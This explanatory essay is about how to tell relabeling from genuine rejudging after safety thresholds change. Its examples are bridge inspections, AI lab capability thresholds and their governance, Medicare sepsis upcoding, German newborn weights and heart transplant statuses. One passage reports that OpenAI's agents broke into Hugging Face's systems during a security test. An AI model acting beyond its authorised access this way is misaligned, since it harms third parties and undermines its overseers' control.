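# Relabeling or rejudging: what assessors do when a safety threshold is revised

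## How to tell a new label from a new judgment

A safety threshold is a written line that turns someone's judgment of a case into an official category. Hospitals use thresholds to decide which patients are urgent, regulators to decide which accidents a company has to report, and banks to decide which loans are sound. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also written thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Organizations revise their thresholds fairly often, sometimes because they have learned more about where the danger begins and sometimes because the old threshold was too expensive. After a revision, the number of urgent patients or reportable accidents usually changes sharply, but this can happen even if nobody has judged any case differently.

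The steps run in a fixed order. An assessor looks at the evidence, such as a scan, an inspection or a set of test results, and forms an estimate, which is what the assessor believes about the case before giving it an official name. The assessor then applies the threshold to turn that estimate into a label, such as "reportable" or "crosses the threshold". The stakes come last. They are whatever the assessor or the organization gains or loses by the label, such as money, work, blame or delay. A danger score of 58 has no such consequences until someone labels the case "unsafe", which can lead to a road closure.

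Because the consequences depend on the label, an assessor who dislikes the label has a reason to adjust the score to get a different one. Moving the threshold changes which cases are worth adjusting, but the incentive to adjust them remains as strong if each label has the same consequences as before.

### Four responses to a moved line

In a hypothetical county, inspectors score every bridge for danger from 0 to 100 and must close any that scores 60 or more. Closures cost the county money and prompt angry phone calls to the inspectors. The state then lowers the threshold to 40. When an inspector believes a bridge is a 45, four things can happen.

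- **Mechanical relabeling.** The inspector writes 45, as before, and the bridge closes. The estimate is the same and the label has changed only because the line moved.
- **Strategic relabeling.** The inspector still believes 45 but writes 38, or enters the bridge under another heading, such as "under repair", that does not trigger a closure.
- **Rejudging.** The inspector goes back to the bridge or to the photographs, looks again, and comes to believe that the right figure is 35, or 55.
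- **Changed conduct.** The county braces the deck before the inspection, and the bridge really is a 38.

Moving a safety threshold gives nobody a reason to change an estimate of danger. The threshold determines what the county does about a given level of danger, and revising it doesn't change the rust on the girders. Mechanical relabeling is therefore the honest response to a revision. The extra closures that result are not evidence of better judgment. An official has no grounds for citing them as proof that inspectors have become more vigilant, nor does a critic for citing them as proof that the bridges are decaying.

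A revision can, however, bring new evidence. If the state lowered the line because a bridge with a score of 50 collapsed, inspectors have learned something about what a 50 means and may reasonably recheck other bridges they scored at 50. But their reason is the collapse, and they would have had it without the new line. The case is harder when the threshold is a sentence rather than a point on a scale, because rewording it can change the question the assessor has to answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company behind the Claude models, has gone through several such rewordings, for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An estimate made for the old question does not carry over to the new one, so a clean comparison requires someone to answer both questions about the same model.

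Changed conduct is also hard to classify as good or bad. Often it is what the people who set a threshold hoped for, because bracing a bridge makes it safer, but it can also be the least work that will bring the score below the threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose the county has 100 bridges, with estimates spread evenly from 0 to 100. Honest inspectors close 40 of them under the old line of 60, and 60 of them under the new line of 40. The next county has the same bridges, but when its inspectors estimate that a bridge is up to 10 points above the line, they record a score up to 10 points below it. They close 30 bridges under the old line and 50 under the new one.

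| | Honest, line at 60 | Honest, line at 40 | Shading, line at 60 | Shading, line at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges closed | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Recorded in the 10 points above the line | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded in the 10 points below the line | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Both counties report 20 more closures, so the rise alone cannot distinguish them. The difference is the cluster of bridges just under the line and the gap just over it, which both move from 60 to 40 when the line does. Economists call such a cluster bunching.

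A change in a bridge's recorded score is not, on its own, evidence that inspectors rejudged the bridge. Under the old line, the shading county's inspectors recorded a bridge they believe to be a 65 as about 55. A 65 is too far above the new line to be worth hiding, so they now record it as a 65. The recorded score of a bridge at 45 drops to about 35. Ten recorded scores go up and ten go down, so to an auditor who follows individual bridges, the files look as if the inspectors had re-examined twenty bridges, when they re-examined none.

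The example also depends on the stakes not changing. If the state had lowered the line and also begun to pay for closures, the inspectors might have stopped shading altogether, and the number of closures would have gone from 30 to 60. Twenty of the extra closures would come from the lower line and ten from the inspectors' candor, but no one could work that out from the total.

### Four tests

**Blind re-reading** is the most direct check. Assessors grade old cases again without seeing the earlier grade and, ideally, without knowing where the threshold now is. The old records are fixed, so later changes in conduct, such as bracing a bridge, can't affect the new grades. If the new estimates match the recorded ones, only the labels have changed. If they differ only for cases near the old threshold, and always in the convenient direction, the likely explanation is strategic relabeling. A difference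 across the whole range points to rejudging.

Prostate cancer grading is a well-known example. Pathologists grade prostate tissue by the Gleason score, which runs up to 10 and rises with how aggressive the cancer looks under the microscope. Albertsen and colleagues (2005) took 1,858 biopsies first graded between 1990 and 1992 and had a specialist in prostate pathology grade them again between 2002 and 2004. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a later review, reports that the specialist gave a higher score to 171 (38%) of the 454 biopsies originally scored 6. The tissue could not have changed in the decade between gradings, so the higher scores came from a change in how it was read.

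The regrading also produced an apparent medical advance. Within each grade, mortality looked lower on the new readings than on the old, although the men and the number of deaths were the same. The same effect appears in the honest county. With the line at 60, the closed bridges have an average danger of 80 and the open ones an average of 30. With the line at 40, the averages are 70 and 20. Both groups now look 10 points safer, while the average over all hundred bridges is still 50. The bridges that moved from open to closed were the most dangerous of the open group and became the least dangerous of the closed group, so moving them lowered both averages. In *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) named this effect after the American humorist credited with a joke about migrants who left Oklahoma for California and raised the average intelligence of both states.

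The prostate comparison has a weakness as a measure of drift over time. The review doesn't report the number or type of the original pathologists, and a single expert did the second reading. Some of the 171 upgrades may reflect the gap between an expert and ordinary practice, which would also have existed in 1990. The review found only four studies of such drift and rated two of them at high risk of bias. A stronger design would mix old and new cases and give them all to the same readers. Even then, the re-reading could show that present readers grade higher without showing whether they see more disease in the tissue or now draw the line between grades in a different place. To distinguish the two, the readers would have to record what they see separately from the grade.

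A second measure that no decision depends on avoids relying on the assessor's judgment. For the bridges, it might be sensors that log how far each deck sags, which nobody consults when deciding on a closure. If closures double and the sagging stays level, the bridges have not changed. If the county has been bracing its decks, the sensor readings will show it.

Feinstein and colleagues used a check of this sort in *The Will Rogers phenomenon*, which compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated between 1953 and 1964 at the same institutions. Six-month survival was higher in the later group as a whole and in each of the three main stages of the disease. But the later patients had many new kinds of imaging, which revealed metastases that caused no symptoms, so doctors assigned many of them to a "bad" stage instead of a "good" one. When Feinstein and colleagues sorted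 both groups by symptoms, which the new imaging could not affect, survival was about the same in both periods.

Moving patients between stages cannot raise the survival of the whole group, so the Will Rogers effect explains only the gains within stages. The paper attributes the whole group's gain to a "zero-time shift", meaning that the later patients, even when judged by the old diagnostic methods, had a better outlook when the count of months began. The doctors were right to rejudge their patients on new evidence, and very likely placed them more accurately, but comparing the new stages with the old still produced a misleading statistic.

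A second measure is only as good as its independence. Once managers learn that auditors watch the sensors, the sensors acquire stakes too.

When there are thousands of cases and no chance of re-reading them, the sign to look for is **bunching that moves with the threshold**. A cluster of values near the threshold proves little on its own, because people like round numbers and inspectors may write 40 out of habit. If the cluster stays at 40 when the threshold is revised, it reflects habit, but if it moves to the preferred side of each new threshold, it is related to the consequences of the label. Where the label is desirable, as when it brings a patient faster treatment, the cluster will sit just above the threshold instead of just below it.

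Bunching does not separate strategic relabeling from changed conduct. Scores cluster at 38 whether a county braces each deck just enough to reach 38 or writes 38 and does nothing, so someone has to inspect the bridges to find out which happened. The test also needs recorded scores, because a file that holds only the words "safe" and "unsafe" cannot show bunching, and it needs many of them. A laboratory that rates a handful of AI models a year will never have enough scores to use it.

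**A neighboring category that grows as the flagged one shrinks** can reveal relabeling even where no scores exist. Suppose that after a revision the county closes 12 fewer bridges than its old records would predict, and the list of bridges "under repair" grows by 12 in the same months. The combined total is unchanged, so the simplest explanation is that bridges have moved from one category to the other. An honest revision also moves cases when it redraws the border between categories. Growth is suspicious when the category's definition did not change, or when the growth exceeds the number of old cases that lay between the old and new thresholds. It is less suspicious if the category was already growing before the revision, or grew just as fast in a state that left its threshold alone.

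### Capability thresholds at AI laboratories

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report defines a capability threshold as the level at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers dangers with no ready precedent.

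No test measures "meaningful help" directly, so people have to judge it. OpenAI begins with automated tests, each with a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders appointed by the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate. The panel weighs the scores against everything else it knows, including how reliable it thinks the tests are. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, and it recommends safeguards. The chief executive or the delegate then makes the final decision, and may do so without the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. It is disputed how much specialist staff supports this process. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the team's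 disbandment in July 2026, but that OpenAI contests the report and says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive the decision afterward. They must approve it beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose much of the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy itself, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The same two people therefore rule on which side of a threshold a model falls and propose where the threshold should be. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical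 Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, according to Google DeepMind (2025), the developers write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release.

Outsiders play a small part. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report if it concludes that a model has crossed its automated-research threshold and it has also cut significant information from the public version. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, object that the company still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment of Google's policy, makes much the same complaint about internal judgment and limited accountability. As in the bridge example, the assessors work for the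 organization that bears the consequences of an adverse finding.

The consequences of declaring a threshold crossed depend on the policy. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if a model was about to reach the next level and the required safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund report that the company gave this as one reason for rewriting the policy, because the consequences of crossing a threshold were serious enough to give Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. This is an unusually plain admission that consequences can influence a label, but it is not evidence that anyone ever skewed an assessment. The commitment was also weaker than it looked, since a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones.

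At OpenAI, a "High" rating requires strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. A "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development, which must halt until the company has specified what would be sufficient. GPT‑6 Astra was the first model rated "Critical", for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical", and that this was enough for it to pause any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. By then the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview*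 (2026) dates the general release to September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

The new label explains only part of the slowdown. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Astra was not one of those agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and the possible "Critical" rating. The slowdown included a two-week pause in one kind of training, a hold on the largest planned run, and new monitoring that uses computing power equal to about 20% of the work it covers. OpenAI would presumably have taken some of these measures for a model rated "High". But it extended the monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools solely because it had determined that the model might be "Critical".

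## Medicare billing categories and the diagnosis of sepsis

An AI laboratory labels only a few models a year, while American hospitals label millions of patients. Medicare, the federal insurance program that mostly covers older people, bases its payments to hospitals on these labels. It used to reimburse hospitals for what they had spent, but since 1984, according to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), it has paid a fixed price for each stay that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group. The group reflects the main diagnosis and, for many conditions, whether the patient also had complications. Hospitals receive the same payment for two patients in the same group even if one costs twice as much to treat, so they gain by treating patients economically, and they also gain by moving patients into a better-paid group.

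Health economists call that move upcoding, but the term has more than one meaning. Federal agencies use it only for fraud. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, use it for any systematic shift toward recording greater severity, including shifts that make the record more accurate. Only the federal meaning matches strategic relabeling, and much of the dispute over the studies below is about how much of the shift they measured fits only the broader one.

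### The 1988 revision

Until 1988, about 40% of Medicare's billing categories came in pairs. One category in each pair paid more and covered patients who were 70 or older or had complications. The other covered younger patients without complications. But among patients without complications, the old cost about as much to treat as the young, so Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated its prices. This part of the reform relabeled patients mechanically. A 75-year-old with an uncomplicated heart rhythm disorder now belonged in the lower category, although nothing about the patient or the doctor's opinion had changed.

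The new prices were, on average, 11% higher for the upper category and 6% lower for the lower one. For a hypothetical pair of categories priced at $5,000 and $3,500, the prices would become $5,550 and $3,290, and the reward for recording a complication would grow from $1,500 to $2,260. The change was greater for patients over 70. Their age alone had previously put them in the upper category, so recording a complication had earned the hospital nothing extra, whereas now it earned the full difference between the two prices.

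Medicare tends to raise a price because costs have risen, so spending and prices move together whether or not hospitals respond to money. This usually makes the hospitals' response hard to measure. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, avoided the problem by using this reform, because the 1988 price changes came from a rule about age. The changes were large for 43% of Medicare admissions. Dafny used a 20% sample of Medicare stays from 1985 to 1991 to compare diagnoses where the price gap had widened a lot with those where it had widened less.

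Hospitals moved patients into the upper categories, especially where the gap had grown more. For-profit hospitals did this the most. The shift brought hospitals an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year in extra payments. Dafny found little sign that they admitted more patients with the affected diagnoses or treated them differently, as measured by total costs, length of stay, surgeries, days in intensive care and deaths in the hospital. Hospitals spread the extra money over the care of patients in all categories.

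The flat figures for care make it unlikely that patients had become sicker or that hospitals had changed their conduct to suit the categories, but they don't show that the new codes were false. Before 1988 a hospital had no financial reason to record an older patient's complications, so some of the new codes must have described complications that doctors had always seen but coders hadn't entered. Honest hospitals could also have added more codes where the price gap was larger, because careful coding paid best there. Dafny's result is therefore strong evidence that financial incentives changed the coding, but weaker evidence about whether the codes became less accurate. It also can't isolate the effect of moving a threshold, because the stakes changed at the same time.

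Labels can drift even when the scale is not revised. In 2007 Medicare introduced a finer scale, with up to three levels of severity for one main diagnosis. Crespin and colleagues followed almost 38 million hospital stays in five states between 2011 and 2019, when this scale was already in place. Stays at the highest level rose by 41% relative to population. If hospitals had kept coding similar patients as they did in 2011, the rise would have been 13%. The average stay remained at 4.9 days throughout. Among heart failure patients, the share with a code for one acute form of the disease rose from 2.7% in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. Crespin and colleagues associate the unexplained growth with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, but treat this estimate as an upper bound because patients may have become sicker in ways that billing data do not record. A before-and-after comparison of any revision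 made in those years would have to subtract this drift first.

### Sepsis in claims and in clinical records

Sepsis is a life-threatening, whole-body reaction to infection, and no single test can diagnose it. Specialists first agreed on a definition in 1991 and have revisited it several times, as *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding* recounts. Under the older definitions, sepsis meant an infection with signs of inflammation throughout the body, and severe sepsis meant that the patient's organs were also failing. In 2016 an international task force narrowed "sepsis" to infection with organ dysfunction, a definition known as Sepsis-3.

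The billing rules changed on a different timetable. New codes for sepsis arrived in October 2002, Medicare issued guidance on using them in October 2003, and the finer payment scale followed in October 2007. Sepsis was at the top of a list of categories whose payments were going up. Gohil, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of Policies on the Rise in Sepsis Incidence, 2000–2010*, studied the effect in 31 million California hospital stays. The rate of sepsis diagnoses nearly tripled over the decade, from 21.1 to 59.9 per 1,000 admissions, while total admissions per resident stayed level.

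The 2003 guidance had the most abrupt effect. The rate of severe sepsis immediately rose by about 4 cases per 1,000 admissions and then climbed faster than before. By September 2007 it had reached 39.2, compared with 30.6 had the earlier trend continued. The new payment scale brought no second jump, although the rate began to climb faster still among patients who already had sepsis on admission. If hospitals had been responding only to money, the payment scale should have had more effect than the guidance. Gohil and colleagues think that training and electronic records led doctors and coders to recognize milder cases they would once have missed, and do not infer an intent to raise revenue. But they had only billing codes, so they could not check whether Californians had also become sicker.

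*Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) used a second measure of sepsis, based on the electronic records of 409 hospitals and not on diagnoses. A program counted a patient as having sepsis if staff had drawn blood to look for bacteria, given antibiotics for at least four days (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and recorded a sign of organ failure at about the same time. These signs included the use of a ventilator, drugs to maintain blood pressure, or a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The same rule applied to every year from 2009 to 2014.

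| Average change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Deaths in the hospital among those cases | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Deaths or discharges to a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% |

Neither the 0.6% rise in cases nor the 1.3% fall in the last row was statistically significant. The billing codes therefore showed an epidemic that hospitals were treating steadily better, while the clinical records showed roughly stable cases and outcomes. Even in the clinical data, part of the apparent progress came from a shift between categories, as fewer patients died in the hospital but more were discharged to hospice.

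The clinical records can serve as a second measure because nurses and doctors order a creatinine test to decide on treatment, and a higher result doesn't by itself raise the payment. But changes in care can also shift the clinical count. Hospitals tested more patients over time for lactate, a substance that builds up in severe illness, so a count that includes lactate rises each year simply because more people get the test. Rhee and colleagues had decided in advance to leave lactate out of the trend. The clinical count rose by 3.5% a year when lactate was included. Earlier use of blood pressure drugs could also inflate the count, and a move from ventilators to gentler breathing support could lower it.

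Some of the new sepsis patients came from the pneumonia category. In a national sample of US hospital stays, admissions with pneumonia as the main diagnosis fell by 27% between 2003 and 2009, while admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis and pneumonia as the second nearly tripled. A pneumonia patient with failing organs can legitimately be recorded under either diagnosis, so the hospital largely chooses which to list first.

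| | Admissions per 1,000 people, 2003 | 2009 | Deaths in the hospital, 2003 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia listed first | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Sepsis first, pneumonia second | 0.4 | 1.1 | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Respiratory failure first, pneumonia second | 0.44 | 0.48 | 25.1% | 19.2% |
| All three together | 6.3 | 5.6 | 8.3% | 8.8% |

Mortality fell in each of the three groups but rose slightly in the three combined, which is the Will Rogers effect again. The two neighboring categories gained only about half of what the pneumonia category lost, so relabeling cannot account for that category's whole decline. The rise in combined mortality is also uncertain. After adjustment for patients' other illnesses, combined mortality fell from 8.3% to 7.8%, but that adjustment relies on billing codes, and Gohil and colleagues found signs that hospitals were also recording other illnesses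 more fully.

In California, Gohil and colleagues found a similar exchange on a smaller scale. Pneumonia as the main diagnosis fell from 3.7% to 2.7% of admissions, while sepsis rose from 1.1% to 4.0%. Even if the entire drop in pneumonia came from patients being reclassified as having sepsis, it would explain only about a third of the increase. Urinary tract infections, another plausible source of reclassified cases, became more common.

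### Fuller coding or upcoding

Hospitals might reply that they used to miss most sepsis and have begun to record it properly. The first claim is well supported. Physicians reviewed 510 patient records for Rhee and colleagues without knowing which codes the patients had received, and found that hospitals had given an explicit code for severe sepsis or septic shock in only 32% of true cases. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* estimates that 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis in 2019 based on record review, compared with 1.0% based on explicit codes.

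The gap arises because coders work from what the physician wrote. *Sepsis in silico*, a 2025 review, notes that they can miss the diagnosis when the physician names only the infection. In December 2025, *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* reported that the strongest predictor of an accurate code was whether the word "sepsis" appeared in the chart. Coded rates do not always rise. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that between 2009 and 2018, sepsis rose by 2.8% a year in clinical records but fell by 4.0% a year in explicit codes.

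But the improvement in recording known cases is too small to explain the American trend. In Rhee and colleagues' data, the share of clinically identified patients who received an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5% in five years, an increase of just over a fifth. Sepsis coding grew by 10.3% a year, or more than 60% over the same period. This rough comparison suggests that most of the additional codes went to patients the clinical rule had not identified. Some of those patients did have sepsis, because the rule missed about 30% of the cases that the reviewing physicians confirmed.

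A more direct test is to track both the share of true cases that receive a code and the share of patients given the code who truly have the condition. Fuller coding raises the first share and leaves the second about the same, whereas a lower threshold for using the code reduces the second. Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015) calculated both for patients with suspected infections at two Boston hospitals in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*. For kidney failure, the share of true cases with a code rose from 59% in 2005 to 88% in 2013, while the share of codes confirmed by laboratory results fell from 65% to 42%.

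| Kidney failure, two Boston hospitals | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who met the laboratory standard | 3,144 | 2,338 |
| Patients with a code | 2,857 | 4,924 |
| Codes that met the laboratory standard | about 1,860 | about 2,040 |
| Codes that did not | about 990 | about 2,880 |

The hospitals assigned about 2,070 more codes for kidney failure in 2013 than in 2005, and only about 180 of the additional codes met the standard. The average rise in creatinine among patients with the code fell from 1.99 to 1.49 milligrams per deciliter. In the same hospitals, the number of patients with a code for shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, tripled from 580 to 1,787 with no significant loss of accuracy. The hospitals' defense therefore holds for shock, but in kidney failure they were mostly applying an old label to milder illness.

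The Boston team deliberately chose a laboratory standard so strict that nobody would dispute the cases that met it, so a physician could sincerely diagnose kidney failure in a patient whose milder illness fell short of it. The figures don't show whether the hospitals' physicians had changed their minds about what counts as kidney failure (rejudging) or their coders had learned which words pay (strategic relabeling).

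Falling mortality among patients with a sepsis code also cannot show whether hospitals are recording cases they used to miss or deliberately upcoding. Coders tend to overlook mild cases, so both practices add patients who are likely to survive. Physicians could provide better evidence through blind reviews of records from before and after a payment change, noting the signs of disease separately from the diagnosis. If the share of codes they confirm stays level, hospitals have been coding more completely. A drop in that share that is steepest where the payment gap grew most would point to upcoding.

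### Newborns' weights in Germany

The hospitals' defense, that they are finding cases they used to overlook, is much weaker for birth weight, which is measured rather than diagnosed. Since 2003, German hospitals have received a fixed payment for newborn care that jumps at eight weight thresholds. In 2010, hospitals received about €13,500 more for a baby just under 1,500 grams than for one just over. Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, examined the official records of about ten million births between 1996 and 2010. In the records for 2008, they found 742 babies with a recorded weight in the 20 grams below 1,500 and 65 in the 20 grams from 1,500 up.

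Scales became more precise in those years and midwives rounded less, which should have moved some recorded weights off every round number. But Jürges and Köberlein saw no such shift at 700, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,700 grams, where no money was at stake. The new payments also had no effect on the recorded weights of stillborn babies, who need no newborn care. A smaller surplus of births just under 1,000 and 1,500 grams already existed before 2003, perhaps because those weights also mark medical categories that hospitals used in their quality reports. Jürges and Köberlein estimate that hospitals recorded about 12,000 newborns in too low a weight class between 2003 and 2010 and gained €114 million as a result.

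A false weight is almost impossible to prove in a single case, since newborns lose about a tenth of their weight in the first days. Staff were less likely to understate the weight of a baby who would probably die, for whom the hospital would receive much less anyway, and more likely to do so for a baby who would need long treatment. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives found it easier to cheat when the payment would then match the expected cost of care. On that reading, staff judged the baby's condition correctly and falsified the record so that the payment would match. The false weights did not mislead the people giving treatment. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann, who studied German hospital births from 2005 to 2011, found that babies with a recorded weight below a payment threshold received neither more nor better care because of it.

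### A definition Medicare has not adopted

Medicare still pays for sepsis under the older, broader definition, known as Sepsis-2, while many private insurers have moved to Sepsis-3. American hospitals therefore work with two thresholds for the same disease. *The Association Between Sepsis Coding and Payment to U.S. Hospitals* (2026) examined 4.2 million Medicare stays in sepsis payment groups between 2016 and 2022. In 22.6% of them, the bill listed no organ dysfunction, so they would not count as sepsis under the narrower definition. Of those patients, 7.7% died within 30 days, compared with 33.4% of the others. Medicare paid an average of $839 more for each stay with no organ dysfunction listed than it would have paid for a simple infection, or about $114 million more a year.

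Medicare's rules allow these labels, so they are not necessarily wrong. But the inspector general of the US health department suspects that some hospitals exploit the broader definition, and HHS-OIG's *Medicare Inpatient Hospital Billing for Sepsis* (2024) announced a study of their billing. The study was still to come in April 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Focus on Sepsis* (2026). Medicare had meanwhile proposed to cut payments, from the 2029 fiscal year, to hospitals where too many sepsis patients return within 30 days, so a sepsis label could cost a hospital money as well as earn it. Medicare proposed to keep using the older definition for these cuts.

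If Medicare adopted the narrower definition and every hospital kept coding as before, about 23% of these stays would lose the label. This estimate includes only mechanical relabeling. Hospitals could keep the label on many of those stays by adding a code for organ dysfunction, and the code for kidney failure had already become much easier to get at the two Boston hospitals.

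## Heart transplant urgency levels after 2018

Since October 2018, a patient's rank on the American waiting list for donor hearts has depended largely on the treatment the patient is receiving. Doctors can therefore raise a patient's rank by choosing a different treatment, while keeping every form accurate. A hospital can add a sepsis code to a bill without changing the patient's care, but moving a patient up the heart list usually requires such a change.

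The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation rules, sorts adults who need a heart into urgency levels called statuses. Suitable patients in status 1 get the first offer, then those in status 2, and so on. According to Transplant Living's *Questions & Answers About Heart Allocation*, if two patients match equally well and share a status, the heart goes to the one who has waited longer in that status. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Colvin, Smith and colleagues, gives 2024 transplant rates of 1,003 per 100 patient-years of waiting in status 2 and 73 in status 6. If those rates stayed constant, the average wait would be about five weeks in status 2 and 16 months in status 6.

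Hearts are scarce, so giving one patient higher priority makes others wait longer, but a physician's first duty is to their own patient. Parker (2021), in *Transplant Center Practices and the Survival Benefit of Organ Transplantation*, quotes a 2018 statement on this conflict by OPTN's Ethics Committee. The committee found it understandable that physicians want to do everything for their patients, but rejected escalating treatment only to improve a patient's place on the list.

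### A higher rank for a pump than for a drug

Before the revision there were three statuses. A doctor could qualify a patient for the top one by prescribing high doses of inotropes, which are intravenous drugs that help the heart muscle pump, or an intra-aortic balloon pump, a catheter device that inflates and deflates in the main artery to help move blood. The top status had filled up with patients whose risks of death differed widely, so OPTN split it into three. Patients on ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates the blood outside the body, now qualified for status 1, those with balloon pumps for status 2, and those on high-dose inotropes only for status 3. For several treatments, the transplant center also had to submit measurements showing cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to sustain the other organs.

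At the same time, OPTN gave patients in statuses 1 and 2 early priority for hearts from up to 500 nautical miles away, compared with 250 for status 3. Studies of the revision therefore measure the combined effect of the new criteria and the greater benefit of being assigned status 1 or 2.

Commenters warned OPTN in 2016 that balloon pumps were easy to insert and that centers would use them to get patients a higher status (Carmack, 2023, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*). OPTN's heart committee tightened the criteria but left the pumps in status 2, because patients with pumps were then dying about as often as others who would qualify for that status.

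### What the centers did

Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared 1,606 patients who joined the list between December 2017 and April 2018 with 1,567 who joined in the same months a year later. They also sorted the earlier patients into the new statuses by treatment, diagnosis and measurements to show what relabeling alone would have produced if doctors had kept treating patients as before.

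| | Change in share of new listings, percentage points |
|---|---|
| ECMO | +1.2 |
| Balloon pump | +4 |
| Exception request | +12 |
| High-dose inotropes | −3 |
| Low-dose inotropes | −18 |
| Status 2, compared with the relabeled earlier group | +14 |
| Status 3, same comparison | −5 |
| Status 4, same comparison | −4 |
| Status 6, same comparison | −8 |

High-dose inotropes had been a route to the top status, and their use fell once they led only to status 3. Parker later followed 96 centers until February 2020 and found that the shift had lasted. The centers had listed 25.5% of patients in status 1 or 2, when their earlier practice implied 7.0%. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 91 of the 96 centers exceeded the expected share, by 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points, so a few aggressive hospitals cannot account for the shift. Colvin and colleagues report that patients on ECMO alone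 or a balloon pump alone received 8.8% of adult heart transplants nationally in 2017 and 33.1% in 2019.

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) calls this the "device game". A balloon pump counts as a sign of need, but a doctor can insert one without any change in the patient's need. This differs from the false birth weights in German hospitals because the patient really did have the pump recorded on the form. It also differs from bracing a bridge because the pump may well help the patient but leads to a label of greater danger.

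### Sicker patients or better care?

Varshney and colleagues compared US transplant centers with hospitals that had no transplant program, looking at patients admitted to cardiac intensive care with acute heart failure and shock (abstract in Physician's Weekly). After the revision, the odds that a patient would receive temporary mechanical support roughly doubled at transplant centers (odds ratio 2.19, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.24). At the other hospitals, the share receiving it hardly changed, from 24.5% to 24.1%. If transplant centers had used more pumps because their patients were sicker or because doctors everywhere had come to prefer pumps, use should have risen at the other hospitals too. The estimate for transplant centers is imprecise, and the comparison group was small, with 53 admissions before the revision and 83 after, but this is the best evidence that the allocation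 rules drove the change.

These devices do not generally help patients who have stiff or thickened heart muscle or were born with heart defects. Yet *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that most of these patients joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in status 2 by the time of transplant, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps.

The death rate among patients with balloon pumps fell. Carmack cites a study by Hanff and colleagues of 3,638 patients in status 2 between 2018 and 2021, of whom 46% qualified through a balloon pump. Those patients died on the waiting list less often than patients with the other status 2 devices, and about as often as patients in status 3. Pumps were also in use before 2018, when patients who had them died about as often as others who met the status 2 criteria. The later fall therefore doesn't prove that the pumps worked, as some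 commenters told OPTN it did. A more likely explanation is that centers had begun to give pumps to patients they would once have managed with drugs. Faster transplants may also have contributed, since half of the status 2 patients in the study received a heart within six days.

Overall survival doesn't settle the question. Quader, Patel and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing*, credit the revision with significant benefits for patients in the most urgent statuses. But comparisons within a status may reflect the Will Rogers effect, since status 2 probably took in milder cases. Colvin and colleagues report that deaths among all adults on the list fell from 14.9 per 100 patient-years in 2013 to 8.7 in 2019, then barely changed, reaching 8.4 in 2024. Much of that improvement may predate the revision.

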